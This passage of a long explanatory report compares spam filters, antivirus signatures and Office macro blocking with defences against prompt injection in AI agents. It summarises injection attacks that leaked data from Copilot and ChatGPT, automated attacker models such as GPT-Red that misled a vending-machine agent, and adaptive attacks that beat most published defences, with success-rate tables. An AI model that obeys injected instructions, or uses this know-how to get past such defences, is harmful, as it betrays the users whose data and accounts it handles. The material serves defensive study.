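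After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added an option to keep outside email away from Copilot, and authentication could also help enforce a rule like this. But if a colleague forwards a supplier's message, the check identifies the colleague's domain, not the author of the forwarded text. The Agentforce attack came through a web form, so there was no sender's domain to check.

### Following the money

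Levchenko and colleagues looked for a weak point outside the mailbox. They traced spam from the message to the sale:

1. They collected almost a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010.
2. Programs visited the sites, followed any redirects, and recorded which companies had registered and hosted them.
3. The researchers grouped the sites by the business behind them. They concentrated on medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.
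4. They placed more than 100 orders and identified the banks that received the money.

One of the medicine adverts came from a botnet and led to a Russian domain whose website ran on a machine in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

Spammers could cheaply replace most links in this chain. A new domain often cost less than a dollar, and hosting was plentiful. But three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Opening a new account for card payments took days or weeks, and the bank could hold back part of a seller's money. Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that Western banks refuse card payments to the banks that handled these sales.

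*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) examined what happened when companies whose products were being copied began complaining to Visa and Mastercard. A company placed a test order, identified the seller's bank account and asked the card network to act. The accounts nearly always disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

After a complaint, the seller's next order went through a different bank in 69% of cases, compared with 45% when an account disappeared without a complaint. No later order succeeded in 21% of cases with a complaint and 18% without, a difference too small to mean much with only 48 accounts. For pirated software, those figures were 38% and 18%, but the 38% is only six of 16 accounts.

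The better evidence comes from the sellers. One software operation told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member soon wrote that all such programmes had closed. The complaints had covered every software seller of this kind, and each new account drew another complaint.

Online pharmacies survived more often. Some disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, and some replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions to give the brands' owners less reason to complain. Others asked customers for identity documents to keep out test buyers, which also drove away real customers. One advertiser said only about 10% of his orders were still going through. McCoy and colleagues conclude that closing accounts works best when someone relentlessly pursues every seller. Google (2015) later listed disrupted payments among the successes against online abuse.

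This was also a form of blocking, but the banks were much harder to replace than a server or a spelling. Theft by prompt injection seldom depends on anything so scarce. Someone who steals a password through an agent needs a place to receive it, and the people who attacked ChatGPT and Copilot found many. Invoice fraud is an exception because the thief needs a bank account, so payment checks are a promising defence against it.

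### Why Gmail can block so much

Google says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If that is 99.9% of all spam, some 14 million messages still get through each day. The 99.9% is best read as a rough figure because Google does not explain on the same page how it counts missed messages. *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026) separately reports 100 million blocked phishing attempts a day.

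Gmail's size helps because one user's report can protect everyone else. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* describes a language model, introduced in 2024, that blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times more user reports each day. Google also has to update its filters quickly. It scans more than 300 billion attachments a week, and 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next, so a fixed list, like the virus signatures in early antivirus software, would soon be out of date.

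Learning from incoming mail also gives attackers a way to corrupt the filter. Nelson reported in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter unusable. The attacker fills those messages with ordinary words, so the filter learns to treat these words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. A large provider is better protected because 1% of its mail is an enormous number of messages.

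Providers can also tolerate mistakes. Dalvi and colleagues call one missed spam message "a relatively insignificant event", because the recipient deletes it. Even a convincing advert achieves nothing until a person decides to buy, and Graham put the response rate at 15 per million messages at most.

### One malicious email and an agent

Shared data and fast updates help protect an agent from attacks that many people receive. A provider that has seen an injected instruction in one mailbox can look for it in all the others. Touil (2026) reports in *Microsoft* that Microsoft's Defender caught almost 10,000 prompt injections in email in four weeks and now quarantines them as phishing. The count doesn't include those that Defender missed.

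An email written for one company gives the provider much less to learn from. A spam campaign needs volume, so the provider can use its first messages to train the filter to block the rest. A data thief may need only one message, and by the time anyone reports it, the data is gone. Testing is also harder for a thief with a single target. Lowd and Meek thought that even 10,000 test messages might not be worthwhile for a spammer if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. That limit doesn't apply to a thief who tests messages on their own subscription to the same assistant.

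A missed attack can do far more harm when the target is an agent, so the filter should be stricter. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the filter should block a message when the odds of spam exceed the points at stake in a wrongly blocked message divided by the points at stake in a miss. With their 10-point penalty for wrongly blocking a message, this ratio is 11 / 2, so the filter blocks messages that are at least 85% likely to be spam. If a miss loses an agent's owner 1,000 points instead of one, the ratio becomes 11 / 1,001, and the filter should block anything with more than about a 1.1% chance of being an attack. Much legitimate mail that mentions payments or passwords might exceed that threshold.

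An injected email may have no human reader to notice that it looks odd. SMTPedia also reported in December 2026 on ReLeak, an attack in which unopened emails could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data through three routes, all of which Microsoft has since patched. Models may also be easier to persuade than shoppers. Even the 0.6% rate at which commercial models followed crude web injections in Khodayari and colleagues' test is 6,000 per million, or 400 times Graham's 15 per million. The comparison is loose, because buying pills is a bigger step than adding a line to a summary.

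Phishing falls between spam and injection. A person still reads the message, but one mistake can be expensive, and the text often looks like ordinary business mail. Graham expected filters to beat spam because spam is mostly sales pitches, and a pitch that reads like the recipient's normal mail would sell very little. A fake invoice can look normal and work just as well, which is how one got past the PIGuard filter in Ma and colleagues' test.

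## Antivirus software and the limits of listing bad programs

Antivirus companies have been in a similar contest over programs for even longer than mail providers have over messages. A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs, and malware is any software written to do harm. An antivirus scanner tries to recognise malware before the computer runs it.

### Signatures and viruses that rewrite themselves

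Early antivirus scanners relied on signatures. When an antivirus company obtained a new virus, its analysts picked out a signature, a sequence of bytes or instructions that they expected to find in that virus and in no legitimate program. Customers' scanners then searched every file for that sequence. A collection of signatures is a blocklist, so it covers only viruses the company has already seen.

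Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gives the example of a virus that writes "1234567" on the first line of each program it infects. A scanner can look for that line, but the virus's author can change it to "123456".

In the 1990s virus writers automated such changes. An encrypted virus keeps its harmful part scrambled, with a short routine that unscrambles it when the program runs. If each copy uses a new key, the scrambled bytes differ every time. The routine itself can't be scrambled because the computer runs it first, so scanners could search for it instead. Virus writers responded with polymorphic viruses, which also vary the routine, for example by adding instructions that do nothing or by reordering the rest. Metamorphic viruses rewrite all of their code whenever they copy themselves, so two copies can do the same damage with hardly any bytes in common.

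### Cohen's proof

Cohen also asked whether a better detector could recognise every virus without error. Suppose someone has written a detector, D, that correctly answers for any program whether it is a virus. A virus writer can then build a program, CV, that contains a copy of D:

1. CV runs D on CV itself.
2. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing.
3. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects other programs.

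In the second step, D calls CV a virus when it is harmless, and in the third, D misses CV when it is a virus. D is wrong either way, so no detector can be right about every program.

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) argues that watching a program's behaviour runs into the same difficulty. A compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a working program, can be used to build a new version of itself, which fits Cohen's definition of a virus. The same actions can therefore come from a legitimate program or a hostile one.

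The proof shows only that every detector makes at least one mistake, and that mistake can be a false alarm about CV, a program that nobody needs. If D misses CV instead, another detector can still catch it. Cohen wrote that for any particular virus there is a detector that can catch it, and for any particular detector there is a virus that can evade it. He thought it might be worth accepting some false alarms and some misses to catch many viruses. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Like the impossibility result for prompt filters, the proof rules out a guarantee of error-free detection but does not establish how often a real product fails.

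### How commercial scanners did on disguised viruses

In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) tested three commercial scanners, Norton AntiVirus, Sophos Antivirus and McAfee Virus Scan, on eight viruses written in Visual Basic. The scanners recognised all eight in their original form. A program then produced between 31 and 5,592 disguised versions of each virus by renaming variables, inserting useless code, reordering instructions or encoding parts of the text.

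One scanner missed 5% of the versions of the Melissa virus and another missed all of them. Reordering and encoding caused the most trouble. Encoded text is hard to check without running the program. But a scanner can handle reordered instructions by following the jumps between them, so these scanners were apparently designed for viruses whose instructions run in the order they appear. Some scanners also failed to detect a virus after a single capital letter was changed to lowercase, even though Visual Basic is not case-sensitive.

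Christodorescu and Jha also worked out which lines of a virus a scanner matched. They encoded one part of the virus at a time and checked whether the scanner still detected it. Lowd and Meek later used test messages in a similar way to learn which words a spam filter treated as signs of legitimate mail. Some virus signatures were a single line, and others were the whole virus. A long signature is less likely to match a harmless program but easier to break. Christodorescu and Jha published signature sizes for four of the viruses, covering twelve pairs of virus and scanner. In the five pairs where the signature was the whole virus, the scanner missed between 75% and 100% of the disguised versions. In the other seven, it missed between 5% and 85%.

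Christodorescu and Jha warn readers not to rank the products by these figures. Eight viruses in one scripting language are a small sample, and the tests did not measure false alarms. The researchers did encounter one false alarm while writing the paper. When they saved a draft that included a table of the signatures, the antivirus software on one author's computer flagged the draft as infected and quarantined it.

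The later paper *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*, by Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, argues that the fault lies in pattern matching itself, because it compares the form of the instructions and ignores what they do. One alternative is to run suspicious code on a simulated processor and watch it. The dissertation *Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks* describes Nemu, a system that does this with code found in network traffic. A scrambled program has to unscramble itself to work, so Nemu can look for that behaviour whatever bytes the program contains.

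### How many forms attack code can take

Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007) asked in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* whether anyone could list every form such unscrambling routines might take. They studied shellcode, small pieces of machine code that attackers insert into a running program through a flaw. The unscrambling routine in shellcode is typically only 30 to 50 bytes long, which should make it the easiest part to recognise.

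Song and colleagues began with six kits that attackers used to disguise shellcode. They scored how varied each kit's routines were, on a scale where random bytes scored 1. Two kits scored below 0.1 because they left long stretches unchanged, and one scored 0.91. A popular kit called CLET did fairly well but put the same nine bytes into every routine, so a signature could catch all of them. The researchers then combined CLET with another kit that hid those nine bytes.

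Next they searched for new routines, limiting themselves to ten-byte sequences to keep the search manageable. There are 2^80 such sequences, or about 10^24. Their program started from about 45,000 known examples, altered and recombined them, ran each result in a simulated computer, and kept those that modified nearby code. After several weeks it had found about two million different sequences and was still finding more. The sequences had no common pattern that a signature or a simple statistical model could capture.

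This is good evidence that the variety is enormous, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that such code "saturates" the space of possible sequences. Two million is a minute fraction of 10^24, and a ten-byte sequence that modifies itself is not yet a working attack. The paper's figure of 2^240 potential signatures for 30-byte routines is an upper limit, because it counts every possible string of that length. But far fewer variants would still be a problem for a defender, since the two million from one search would already make a very long list.

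### Blocking macros in Office files

Blocks on whole types of file also helped antivirus companies. The best-documented case is macros, small programs stored inside documents, for example to update a spreadsheet every month. Criminals emailed documents with hostile macros and gave recipients a reason to click the button that let the macros run. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) quotes the security company Expel, which found that 82% of attacks leading up to ransomware in early 2022 began with a macro-enabled Word document or a zipped JavaScript file.

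Companies could already block macros from the internet, but the setting was off by default. Sophos' *Office macro security* criticizes Microsoft for taking at least 20 years to change this. Microsoft disabled Excel 4.0 macros, an older kind, by default in January 2022, according to Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* (2022). In February it announced that it would also block VBA macros, the newer kind, by default in files from the internet.

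Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains how the VBA block works. Windows attaches a label, the Mark of the Web, to files that arrive from the internet. When Office opens a labelled file, it blocks the macros unless an exception applies, such as a signature from a publisher that the company trusts. The warning no longer includes a button for enabling macros, though users can still remove the label in the file's properties. The check doesn't examine the macro's code, so disguising the code doesn't help the attacker.

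Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* compares email attacks in October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns with macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66%. Campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files (single files that hold others) rose by nearly 175%. Shortcuts alone rose by 1,675%, which implies they were rare before.

Attackers could get around the block by putting a document inside a container file. The downloaded container got the label, but the document inside did not, so Office treated the document as if it had not come from the internet.

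The VBA block reached Office's main release only on 27 July 2022, after the period Proofpoint had measured. VBA campaigns had already fallen from just under 70 in October to about 21 in June, according to Computer Weekly. Many criminals seem to have moved away from VBA macros when Microsoft announced the block, before it took effect. The number of campaigns rose slightly in March and April 2022, but the decline resumed and lasted. IBM recorded 93% less spam with VBA macro documents in 2023 than the year before, and almost none after late March.

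No single file type replaced macros. The table is based on Proofpoint's later findings, as reported in CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* and by Cybersecurity Dive.

| Replacement | What happened |
|---|---|
| ISO container files | Rose in early 2022, then fell sharply after Microsoft repaired part of the labelling gap in November |
| Windows shortcuts | Peaked in June and September 2022 |
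| Web-page attachments that assemble malware on the victim's computer | Rose from June to October 2022, and again in February 2023 |
| PDF files | Rose from December 2022 |
| OneNote files | Spiked in early 2023 |

One group that had used macros almost exclusively tried as many as six different methods in a month.

The block worked as intended and nearly closed a route that criminals had relied on for two decades. Their replacements tended to last only months, and they had to spend time repeatedly building and testing new methods. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* attributes most of this upheaval to the macro block. But Proofpoint counted campaigns, and a campaign may infect thousands of people or nobody, so its figures can't show how many infections the block prevented.

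Some later attacks don't need a hostile attachment. In a ClickFix attack, a web page shows a fake problem and persuades the visitor to run a command to fix it. SC Media reports that ClickFix was the most common way into a victim's system on Microsoft's 2025 list, at 47% of attacks, compared with 35% for phishing. The mix of methods also keeps changing. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) recorded that phishing by QR code declined in the third quarter of 2026, while phishing pages behind a test for human visitors recovered.

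### Listing the good programs instead

In a 2005 essay, Marcus Ranum, a designer of early firewalls, named "enumerating badness", or relying on blocklists, as one of the dumbest ideas in computer security. He argued that new malware keeps appearing, while any one computer needs only a modest number of programs, so its owner should list those programs and block everything else.

Two years later, Song and colleagues similarly concluded that describing normal content was more promising than describing attacks, because attacks could vary so much.

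A list of permitted programs works well on a cash machine or a shop till, which runs the same few programs for years. It is harder to maintain on a programmer's computer, which runs newly written code all day. The list also has to cover whatever the permitted programs can run. For example, any office computer's list would include Word, which before 2022 would run a stranger's macro after one click.

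Exceptions create the same problem that trusted domains created for Copilot. Microsoft warns that Office will run every macro signed with a trusted publisher's certificate, and that anyone with permission to add files to a trusted SharePoint site can also add macros there.

Ranum's critics can reply that signatures stop common attacks and that comparing a file with known sequences takes little computing power. A match also tells the owner which malware to remove. Criminals often reuse code, so a signature taken from the shared part can catch several versions of a program. Christodorescu and Jha note that the Sobig worm went through versions A to F in 2003 with only small changes each time. Song and colleagues, though pessimistic, did not want defenders to abandon signatures at once. It makes sense to keep signatures for the attacks they catch without depending on them for the rest.

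AI may weaken this reply by making new variants easier to produce. *Malware with AI-Powered Code Mutations* (Pereira, 2025) reports that Google found early signs of malware that uses AI to rewrite its own code. *Касперский нашёл вредонос? ИИ перепишет его и попробует снова* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes an automatic cycle in which AI rewrites malware that the antivirus program Kaspersky has caught, then tries again. So far the results look modest. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Unit 42 examined 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12 had reached computers in real use. That count doesn't show whether scanners stopped the other 393 or nobody sent them out.

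### Limiting what a bad program can do

Operating systems and processors changed the contest more deeply, by restricting programs that no scanner had recognised.

One restriction limits a program's privileges, meaning what it has permission to do. A virus normally gets the permissions of whoever runs the infected program. In 1983 Cohen planted an experimental virus in a new program on a shared Unix computer, with the administrators' consent. In each of five trials he gained full control of the system within an hour, because users with increasing authority ran infected programs. If people do their everyday work from accounts that can't change the system, a virus they run can't change it either.

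A sandbox goes further and separates programs from each other. On a phone, for instance, each app has its own storage and needs permission to read the user's contacts. Cohen showed that dividing a system into isolated parts confines an infection to one of them. He considered complete isolation the only provably safe policy, but unacceptable to people who want to use each other's work. A practical sandbox therefore has openings, and attackers look for flaws in them.

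Memory protections work against shellcode without having to recognise it, so it makes no difference whether the code comes in one form or two million. In a typical attack, the attacker sends a program more data than it has room for. The excess overwrites the stored address of the program's next instruction with the address of the shellcode, which is hidden in the attacker's data. Software can detect the overwriting by checking whether a value next to the stored address has changed. It can also place code and data at random positions in memory, so the attacker can't predict which address to use. And the processor can refuse to run anything in memory that the operating system has marked as data. Attackers partly got around these protections by stringing together pieces of the program's own code, which the processor does allow to run.

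Marking memory as data works because the computer has a separate operation for running code. Cohen observed that data and programs aren't fundamentally distinct, since the difference depends on how a system interprets the information. But engineers can decide where a system interprets information as a program. Office can show a document without running its macros, and Cohen pointed out that a system that can only display files can't be infected by one.

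A language model has no such display-only mode, because it reads an email with the same mechanism it uses to read the user's request. In this respect, an agent is less like a processor and more like the person in a ClickFix attack, who reads a page and follows its instructions.

Antivirus companies also face this problem when they use language models to examine malware. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes techniques that malware authors are developing to obstruct such analysis. The scanner that quarantined Christodorescu and Jha's draft made a mistake, but it could not have followed the quoted virus code as instructions, whereas a language model reading a paper about prompt injection might follow one of the examples.

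## Training the model to ignore instructions in its reading

Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions it finds in a file by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which token it tends to produce next.

The main argument for putting a defence in the model is that it can act on the attacker's text whichever channel carried it. Researchers got data out of ChatGPT and Copilot through image links, page requests, DNS lookups and Microsoft's own servers, and each route needed its own fix. If the models had ignored the injected instructions, all of these attacks would have failed. A model trained to ignore such instructions could also stop attacks that send no data out, such as the email that put a fake priority task into an employee's summary.

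Every product that runs a trained model also benefits from the training, whereas OpenAI had to build its URL check into each app separately and missed some apps. Unlike many filters, the model has the user's request in its context, and it can decode any encoded instruction it could follow.

All this assumes that what a model learns from the attacks in its training carries over to other attacks and other channels.

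### Ranking the sources of instructions

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) ranks the parts of a model's input, with the developer's message first, the user's message second and text returned by tools last. A lower-ranked instruction is aligned if it fits the higher-ranked instructions and misaligned if it conflicts with them.

They built different training examples for the two cases:

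1. For aligned instructions, a language model split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into smaller instructions and spread them over the ranks. The model in training had to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
2. For misaligned instructions, they added a conflicting instruction at a lower rank. The model in training had to give the answer it would have given without the addition.

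For web pages and tool results, they simplified matters by treating every instruction as misaligned.

The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo 63% better at resisting attempts to extract the developer's instructions. It also made the model more than 30% better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model produce forbidden content, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. But the trained model refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

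### Giving data its own slot

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, imitate the separate slots that protect databases from SQL injection.

Ordinary software first uses reserved markers to separate the developer's instruction from the outside text in the input. It also deletes any copies of those markers from the outside text, so an attacker can't fake the start of a new instruction section.

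Training then teaches the model what the sections mean. Chen and colleagues took a public collection of instructions with accompanying data and, in some examples, added a second instruction to the data. The correct answer in those examples follows only the first instruction.

Deleting the markers is deterministic, but the model still receives a single sequence and has only learned to treat part of it differently. StruQ stopped nearly all hand-written attacks on two small open models. GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's internal calculations to find effective strings of characters, still succeeded 58% of the time on one of them, down from 97%.

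### Pairs of good and bad answers

StruQ's training shows the model only correct answers. *SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) also shows it an answer to avoid. For the garden club newsletter that asked assistants to mention tulips, a training example would look like this:

| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction section | The user's request for a summary |
| Data section | The newsletter, including its request for a line about tulips |
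| Preferred answer | A summary without the extra line |
| Rejected answer | The line about tulips |

Software can produce many such examples by pasting the instruction from one ordinary training item into the data of another. The preferred answer responds to the item's own instruction, and the rejected answer responds to the pasted one.

For each example, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

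loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(g) / π₀(g)) − log(π(b) / π₀(b))])

Here π(g) and π(b) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the good and the bad answer, and π₀ denotes the same probabilities before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training may move the model from its starting point.

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the good answer twice as likely and the bad answer a thousand times less likely. The loss then falls to about 0.38. Most of the reduction comes from making the bad answer less likely, which StruQ's training never does directly.

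SecAlign kept the success rates of various attacks below 10%, even when the attacks were much more sophisticated than those in its training data. *Meta SecAlign* (2025) applied the method to two of Meta's Llama models, the larger with 70 billion parameters, and released the resulting models for anyone to use.

### Training against an automated attacker

A determined attacker writes better injections than software that pastes one training item into another. Developers can get harder examples by using reinforcement learning to train an attacking model to write injections that work. The model tries different injections, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

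Rewarding an automated attacker is difficult because attackers can want almost anything, from a leaked password to a reply in the wrong language, and no single grader can detect every kind of success. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) automatically generates rewards to suit different goals. Google DeepMind (2025) used automated injections that sought sensitive information to train Gemini to ignore them and answer the user's original request. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in Atlas's browser agent.

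OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models and keeps for internal use. Its training works like this:

1. OpenAI sets up a scenario in which a defending model has a task and GPT-Red controls part of what it reads, such as a banner on a web page, the body of an email or a tool's output.
2. GPT-Red writes an injection, sees how the defender responds and tries again.
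3. GPT-Red earns a reward if the injection achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists and completes its original task.
4. Training updates both models. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

Because the defender has to complete its task, it can't earn the reward by refusing everything.

Training GPT-Red took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. After training, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

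GPT-Red also succeeded outside its training scenarios. It attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation of it. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The attackers in the new tests knew how each defence worked and had plenty of computing power.

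The automated attacks all repeated a loop of proposing texts, scoring the results, keeping the best ones and using them to improve the next proposals. Nasr and colleagues built this loop in three ways. The first used gradients, which are calculations from inside the model that indicate which change to a text would help the attack most. The second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the most successful texts. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

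| Family | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 90% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |
| Secret checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% once the attack took account of its design |

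Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds protective wording found by a search. Data Sentinel hides a secret word in the prompt and checks whether the model still repeats it after reading the outside text. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call anyway, the call probably came from an injection.

Human attackers beat every defence they faced. Gradient attacks were the least reliable automated method. Many earlier tests of trained defences had used gradient attacks such as GCG, so a model could pass them by resisting odd strings of characters and still follow a well-written paragraph.

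StruQ and Meta SecAlign therefore failed almost completely, despite their good results against fixed attacks. Circuit Breakers, the other trained defence, is designed to disrupt a model's internal activity when the model starts to produce harmful content, so its failure has less bearing on injected instructions.

The defeated systems were open models trained mostly on simple, fixed examples. GPT-5.6 was trained against an attacker that improved along with its opponents, so its failure rate may well be far lower. The adapted attacks in *AutoDojo*, for instance, succeeded in under 2% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 without a filter. But GPT-Red, a trained attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.1, a commercial model from 2025, in 84% of the scenarios in one test.

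OpenAI reversed the order for GPT-5.6. It finished training the attacker, GPT-Red, and then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. A harder test would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 itself.

*PISmith* (2026) shows how an outsider can train such an attacker by sending texts to a defended model and reading its replies. When a defence blocks nearly everything, the attacker earns almost no rewards, and ordinary reinforcement learning soon settles on a few texts that don't work. PISmith keeps the attacker trying varied texts for longer and gives extra weight to its rare successes. It outperformed seven other attack methods, and the leading defences remained vulnerable across 13 benchmarks. It also worked against agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano, though both are small models.

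### Results for recent models

The security company Gray Swan ran the largest public test with the help of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. In the test, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). An attack had to mislead the agent without the user noticing.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 8,648 successful attacks, about 3% of all attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked in about half of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, so an attacker can practise on one company's model before trying another's.

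Human attackers may also miss many attacks that work. When OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios and ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, while human attackers had succeeded in 13%.

The next table lists newer figures. Most come from system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, as reported by VentureBeat, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Digital Applied (2026) and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The Gemini figure comes from a leaderboard, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*. Figures without a note on safeguards may or may not include their effect.

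| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, safeguards off | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
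| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards off | Rate per attempt | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Adaptive tests | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection by GPT-Red | Rate per attempt | 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | Rate per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
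| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LivePI benchmark | Overall rate | 29.6% | Wizwand |

OpenAI's reported failure rate of 0.05% is for users who try to override higher-ranked instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was about 75 times as high for injections in web pages, emails and files. The tests differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the higher rate is the relevant one for an assistant that reads other people's text.

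The failure rate in Claude's browser tests fell from 31.5% with Opus 4.8 to 0% with Opus 5. Safeguards around the model may account for part of the gain, because the 31.5% excludes them and the 0% applies to Anthropic's own software. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.3%, if the scenarios are a fair sample of what an agent meets.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single robustness score, 0.963, based on known attacks, while Anthropic tested four settings against an attacker that adapted. Google's model card for Gemini 3 gives no figure. On LivePI, which tests several companies' models, Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 10.7%, and GPT-5.3-Codex had 27.2% (lower is better).

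Newer models aren't always more resistant to injected instructions. On OpenAI's measure, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.2% with GPT-5.4 to 3.7% with GPT-5.5. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 worse than Opus 4.7 at resisting attacks in coding.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has since described it as the company's most robust model so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are all newer than the models in the table.

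### What happens over many attempts

If each of an attacker's n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
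| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Actual attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten, which is close to the reported rate, but 99% after a hundred. The gap was larger when Opus 4.6 operated a screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, so eight independent attempts would be enough to reach 78.6%, but the attacker needed 200 to reach that rate.

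The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent always fails in one scenario out of a hundred and never fails in the rest. Its average failure rate is 1%, but a hundred attempts at each scenario still succeed in only 1% of them. In general, if attempts within a scenario are independent and p varies between scenarios, then

1 − E[(1 − p)^n] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])^n

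where E is the average over scenarios. Putting the average rate into the simple formula therefore overstates the danger, as it did for both Claude models.

An attacker who learns from failures, as GPT-Red and PISmith do, can raise the overall chance of success, because later attempts are more likely to work than the first. The 63% therefore illustrates how quickly a small risk can grow, and the true figure for a given agent could be lower or higher.

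The risk also depends on whether the attacker needs a particular victim. Sending the same email to a hundred companies that use the same assistant repeats nearly the same test. If the model ignores the email at the first company, it will probably ignore it at most of the others, but an email that works at one could work at many. This is a drawback of training the defence into the model, since every product that runs the model shares its weaknesses.

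### Whether training only builds a blocklist

A reader might suspect that adversarial training works like the URL checks and virus signatures, as another blocklist, but stored in the model's weights. If so, the model would resist the kinds of attack it was trained on, but a new kind would work until the next round of training.

Some of OpenAI's own results support this. An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that imitate the model's private reasoning, and they succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on GPT-5.1. After OpenAI trained later models against such attacks, the rate fell below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is much like an antivirus company adding a signature for a new virus. OpenAI also reports that training the attacker further has found new threats that break existing models.

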